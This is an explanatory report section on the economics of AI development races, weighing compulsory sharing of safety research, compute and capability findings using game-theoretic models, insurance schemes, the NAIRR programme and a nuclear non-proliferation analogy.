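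Later work gives some support to each side. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that pause when their technology is slightly ahead of what safety research can handle and race when it is far ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes in a review of such models that hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to sustain. However, participants in the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, which suggests that telling a company it is losing could be harmful. They also responded to their opponent's last move. The game was simplified, though, and companies may behave differently.

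A law could avoid part of the problem by requiring developers to tell all their rivals about newly discovered dangers, but to give capability scores, which show who is ahead, only to a regulator.

### When companies would cooperate anyway

Askell and colleagues, writing while they worked at OpenAI, see responsible AI development as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them took care, but each gains by being less careful. They think companies can solve this problem and still compete, as long as they stop competing on how little they spend on safety. Drug companies also gain from being first, but regulation, liability and customers keep them from neglecting safety to get there.

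They name five things that make cooperation more likely:

- Companies trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- A company gains little by cheating while the others cooperate.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

A compulsory sharing rule mainly affects what a company risks by cooperating and what it gains by cheating. A developer that publishes its safety research voluntarily may get nothing back, whereas a law obliges its rivals to publish theirs too. A penalty for withholding results makes cheating less attractive only if someone can detect it, which is one reason Askell and colleagues also recommend opening AI development to more oversight.

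They also recommend joint research. If developers work on a safety problem together from the start, none of them has a finished result to give up, and they can agree on how to split the cost before they know who will make the discovery. However, companies would still have a reason to keep their best people for private projects.

Askell and colleagues' argument applies only if being first is at least moderately valuable. They accept that it may not be, since a company that arrives later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Companies would then face less pressure to cut corners, but they would have more reason to wait for others to do the work.

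### Paying for research through insurance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a way to make all large developers pay for joint safety research. The law would require them to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. A company could not meet the requirement by setting up an insurer just for itself. The author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the article.

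An insurer can profit from safety research that reduces the claims it pays. Suppose insurance covers the expected loss of 6 at each of the three developers in the earlier example. An insurer that covered only one of them would save 6 in claims, so it would not spend 10 on the research. A mutual insurer that covered all three would save 18. It could charge each member 3.33 for the research and lower each member's premium by 6. No member could wait for the others to pay, because the law would require all three to buy the insurance.

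The mutual would own the finding from the start and could give it to every member. No developer would have to give up a lead it had paid for. Developers could also keep their own research private, so the scheme would preserve more of their usual reasons to invest than a general duty to share would.

But insurance could weaken one of those reasons. An insured developer no longer bears the loss of 6, so a private safety finding is worth only the 5 it gains from having the safest product. It would stop doing the research unless the mutual lowered its premium by at least 5 in return. To set that discount, the mutual would have to judge how much a finding reduces the risk of a catastrophe, with few or no past catastrophes to learn from.

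## When would compulsory sharing of compute and capability findings leave investment intact?

Companies would probably keep building data centres they had to share if users paid enough to cover the cost and the risk that the capacity goes unused. A duty to publish capability findings is more likely to reduce research, because much of a finding's value to a developer is the lead it gives over rivals. But if the research is dangerous enough, reducing it could be the rule's main benefit.

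Compute is a rival good, so an unpaid duty to share it takes capacity away from the owner, much as a tax on building data centres would. But a developer that publishes a capability finding can still use it and loses only its lead over competitors.

### What users would have to pay for compute

Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build. There is a 60 per cent chance that demand for computing will be strong and the capacity will be worth 200 to its owner, and a 40 per cent chance that demand will be weak and the capacity will be worth 20. The expected value is 128, so the company builds.

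Now suppose the law lets other firms claim half of the capacity. They want it only when demand is strong.

| What other firms pay for half the capacity | Owner's return if demand is strong | Owner's return if demand is weak | Average | Does the company build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing duty | 200 | 20 | 128 | Yes |
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 68 | No |
| 50, only if they use it | 150 | 20 | 98 | No |
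| 60, only if they use it | 160 | 20 | 104 | Yes |
| 50, whether or not they use it | 150 | 70 | 118 | Yes |

A price of 50 covers half the cost of the data centre, but the company doesn't build because it receives the money only when demand is strong. European telephone companies faced the same problem when they had to lease new lines at cost. The regulator could set a higher price, which in this example would have to be a little over 53. It could also make the other firms commit to paying before anyone builds, so they bear part of the risk.

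Only a price of 100 would leave the owner as well off as without the law, because half the capacity is worth that much to it when demand is strong. The owner might want even more from a direct competitor, which could use the computing time to take the owner's customers.

A small duty to share without payment might do little harm. If the owner had to give away 20 per cent of its capacity when demand was strong, its average return would be 104 and it would still build. But the same duty would stop a data centre that was only just worth building. If a law covered only spare capacity, owners could avoid it by finding some use for every chip.

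### Buying compute for researchers

A government that wants researchers to have more compute can also buy it. Owners then receive a price they agreed to, so they have at least as much reason to build as before. Taxpayers pay for the compute, and other customers may pay more for a while if chips are scarce.

The main US programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computing, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. Its partners include companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Government Executive (2026), the pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making the programme a permanent part of its research infrastructure.

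In September 2026 NSF announced a centre to run it. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years for this work, and that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. The award, about $7 million a year, pays for coordination, a common website, training and support, while federal, academic and private providers supply the computing.

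NSF counts more than 25 private partners and over 800 research projects in NAIRR. It also plans to coordinate the programme with regional hubs to give more researchers access to computing. The programme's legal status is less settled, and MeriTalk reports that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill earlier in the year to establish it formally.

The programme doesn't force any company to share, and most of its users are unlikely to compete with frontier developers, so it should do little to discourage private investment. It also does little to help smaller developers catch up with the leaders, though some supporters of compulsory sharing would want it to help them do so.

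### Does more equal compute make AI safer?

Helping a smaller developer catch up could make AI more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win, but nobody gets the prize if there is a disaster.

In the model, a developer's performance *p* and safety *s* are

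*p* = *B* × *P*^*β* and *s* = *A* × *S*^*α* / *p*^*θ*.

*P* is the compute the developer uses for performance, and *S* is the compute it uses for safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive that compute is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly the results improve as compute increases. Safety is measured as odds, so a value of 4 means the developer is four times as likely to avoid causing a disaster as to cause one. The most important number is *θ*, which measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance improves.

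Suppose *α* and *β* are both one half, and a developer with safety odds of 4 to 1 gets four times as much compute for each purpose. Its performance doubles. What happens to safety depends on *θ*:

- If *θ* is 0, better performance doesn't make safety harder. The odds improve to 8 to 1, so the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 80 to 89 per cent.
- If *θ* is 1, the extra safety work only keeps up with the extra performance, and the chance stays at 80 per cent.
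- If *θ* is 2, safety work falls behind. The odds drop to 2 to 1 and the chance to 67 per cent.

Cheaper compute for everyone therefore makes identical developers safer when *θ* is below *α*/*β*, which is 1 in this example, and more dangerous when *θ* is above it.

Jensen and colleagues then simulated a leader that gets twice as much performance as a laggard from the same compute, and let one of them buy compute at half price. If either developer can cause a disaster and *θ* is low, helping the laggard is safer than helping the leader, because both are willing to invest in safety, whereas a bigger lead would push the laggard to cut corners. If *θ* is high, helping the laggard brings the two closer together, and both neglect safety to get ahead. Helping the leader is then safer, and at the highest values of *θ*, helping nobody is safest.

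If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, helping the leader is safer than helping the laggard unless better performance makes safety work much easier. Jensen and colleagues think a high *θ* is probably more realistic.

A compulsory sharing rule might have a stronger effect than the simulated discount, because it would both take compute from the leader and give it to the laggard. The simulations did not include such a transfer. The results also come from solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, not from a mathematical proof.

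Giving compute to the more careful developer isn't always safer either, because its rival may take more risks to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that. In the simulations, helping the careful developer was reliably better only when its rival thought safety was very easy to achieve and only the winner could cause a disaster. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the research, suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than changing prices alone. A sharing rule could likewise require anyone who wants access to another company's compute to pass a safety audit.

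### How many developers share the compute

The number of developers matters, as well as the gap between them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed amount of resources is spread over more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

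More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above a certain threshold. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work, extra resources may make AI safer when there are few firms, because each can put more into safety as well as speed.

The same cutoff separates markets where firms expect to gain from achieving AGI from markets where they expect to lose but race anyway. Suppose AGI is worth 5 to the winner, a catastrophe would cost every firm 30, and the chance of one is 20 per cent. The winner averages −2, because it gains 5 four times out of five and loses 30 otherwise. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But each firm still has a reason to race, because if it lets a rival win it averages −6, with the same loss in a catastrophe and no chance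 of the prize.

A duty to share compute with new competitors could push an industry past this cutoff, but sharing with researchers who aren't in the race would not. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a possible role for a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, which could encourage private firms to slow down too.

### Why laboratories race

How much a duty to publish reduces capability research depends on how much of the reward comes from being ahead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan examines the case where that share is large and the research could cause a catastrophe.

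Gan's model has three identical laboratories. It covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI models until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses 5 per cent of its compute for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers.

The three laboratories go faster than they would if they decided together, for two reasons. First, they are competing for a commercial prize worth half of what the industry stands to gain. A laboratory that is a year ahead of both rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning it, compared with one third if all three are level. Second, a catastrophe at any laboratory would ruin all three, but each laboratory counts only its own loss when deciding how fast to go.

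A laboratory that delays by a month loses about 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and another 2.5 per cent because a rival is more likely to win the prize. It will accept the delay only if doing so raises its chance of escaping catastrophe by at least 2.75 per cent, for example from 50 to 51.4 per cent.

A delay by one laboratory reduces the danger only a third as much as a delay by all three. No laboratory would therefore choose to wait on its own unless a month's delay by all three improved everyone's chance of escaping the danger by about 8.3 per cent. If a rule slowed them all equally, nobody would fall behind, and the laboratories would gain from waiting even if the improvement were only slightly more than 0.25 per cent.

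### What happens if every finding is public

Now suppose that all three laboratories publish their capability findings immediately, so that they advance together. Research that would move one laboratory forward by three months if kept secret instead moves all three forward by about one month.

The laboratory is no longer any closer to winning the prize, because its rivals have advanced just as far. The extra danger is unchanged, because three laboratories have each advanced by one month instead of one advancing by three. But the laboratory itself has gained only one month, so it has the same reason to slow down as if the three decided together.

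The table shows the results of Gan's model with each force present or absent. The 37-month figure comes from putting the research share into his formula for the length of the period.

| What makes laboratories hurry | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize and the shared hazard | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
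| The shared hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The laboratories race at the speed in the top row. If they publish everything at once, or follow a rule that sets the best common pace for them, they go at the speed in the bottom row. Their research does not stop the period from ending, because the compute they own keeps growing and even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount.

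Compulsory publication would cut the share of compute used for capability research by more than 99 per cent. That cut is the purpose of the rule, though it would be a serious loss in most industries. It would give the laboratories another 51 months to learn how to make AI safe before they build the most dangerous systems.

In exchange for this benefit, people would wait more than four years longer for the most capable AI and for any medicines or other inventions it might produce. The model doesn't count what people would lose by waiting, or the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the laboratories. Gan therefore calculates what would be best for the laboratories, not for society.

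A less extreme rule would still help in the model. If a common rule could delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months, laboratories would spend 7.7 per cent of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent.

### How far to trust these numbers

Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not a forecast. The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, then works out how much a head start must matter for them to do so. The model therefore can't show that real laboratories race this hard.

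Gan also tries a lower risk of 25 per cent. The best common pace then reduces the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 per cent, with 0.72 per cent of compute going to capability research. Slowing down still helps, but much less than in the main scenario. Averaged over which force Gan removes first, the prize accounts for 44 per cent of the extra risk from racing, compared with 65 per cent in the main scenario.

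Real publication would also fall short of what the model assumes, for several reasons:

- If laboratories publish after a delay, they keep a head start for that long, which brings back part of the contest.
- If they can keep some research private, they have a reason to speed up that research.
- Foreign rivals could read the findings too. The model doesn't include them, and they might use the findings without publishing their own.

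Unequal compute could also bring back competition between laboratories. In Gan's model, laboratories that share their findings reach each new level of capability together. In practice, a company with more chips could put a published method to use sooner than its rivals. A duty to publish might then lead companies to compete by building data centres instead of doing research.

The model also simplifies safety by assuming that every laboratory spends a fixed 5 per cent of its compute on it and that each month of work adds the same amount of safety knowledge. If a month added much less, slowing down would be less useful. If time brought no new safety knowledge, going slowly would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and neither the laboratories nor a common rule would slow the research.

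### Better safety research and the White House Accord

Gan's model also shows why making safety research more productive is not enough to stop a race. If each month of safety work teaches laboratories 25 per cent more, they raise capability research from 50 to 61 per cent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 66 per cent, instead of the 63 per cent it would reach if they kept the same pace.

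This is risk compensation, as in the safety-performance tradeoff model, but it is only partial. With larger improvements in safety research, laboratories offset between a quarter and about a third of the gain by racing faster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a related result with a different model. In one version, firms may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as the technology can.

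Requiring laboratories to do more safety research has a similar effect. When Gan raises the share of compute for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, laboratories put all the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent, but it would be 4 per cent with the same amount of safety work and a common pace.

He concludes that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because its voluntary audits don't limit how fast a company develops AI. The audits could still make AI safer by leading companies to do more safety work, but each company would gain as much as before from speeding up. The model doesn't cover how well the audits will find problems.

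If only one of the three laboratories adopted the slow common pace, the other two would cut capability research from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent. A rule that bound all three would reduce the chance by about four times as much. A promise by all three to slow down would not hold without enforcement, since each could gain by breaking it.

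### Trading discoveries for restraint

A leader might share only some of its discoveries and ask for something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two rival states trying to develop transformative AI. Research can lead to discoveries but also to accidents that harm both states. Under the deal they study, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one.

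The leader therefore keeps the same advantage and still has a reason to invest. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for the research. Both face fewer accidents, because only the leader does risky research and it shares only what it has already tested. If either breaks the deal, the race starts again.

The size of the lead often determines whether the leader and the laggard will both agree to the deal. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, both agree only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard would rather try to win if it is only one behind, and a leader who is three or more ahead is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries.

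Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing the race by three quarters, no deal was possible at any gap between the leader and the laggard. The laggard was willing, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to share. If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind may give up without a deal.

Paying the laggard in cash not to race can fail where sharing discoveries works. The leader would pull further ahead while it paid, until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Regular sharing avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to start racing again, though in some other cases only cash works.

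Each side might also cheat in secret. Stafford and Trager found that a deal could sometimes survive even if the leader couldn't see whether the laggard was doing research. This was more likely when transformative AI was far off or accidents were costly, because the laggard then gained less from secret research. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand one over on fixed dates. But an unlucky leader may have no discovery to hand over, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

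Stafford and Trager's deal preserves the leader's investment because the leader always stays ahead, whereas Gan's form of publication slows research by preventing anyone from staying ahead. A law requiring developers to publish their findings after a year would be a compromise between the two. It would protect more of the reward for research than immediate publication would, but also more of the incentive to race. Unlike the deal, it would not require the laggard to give anything up. Companies that tried to make such a deal themselves could break competition law, since one of them would be agreeing to stay out of a market.

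Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return could get help with civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union at first negotiated only a ban on spreading weapons. Other countries objected that this would permanently divide the world by who had the bomb, and the final 1968 text included articles on sharing peaceful technology.

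About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may be one reason, though some countries also had less need for a bomb because a nuclear-armed ally protected them. The evidence on sharing civilian nuclear technology is mixed. Some studies find that countries that received it were more likely to seek weapons, but one of these studies also finds that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

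The same difficulty could be worse for AI. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but a finding that makes a harmless AI model cheaper to train might also help a laggard build the kind of model it has promised not to build.
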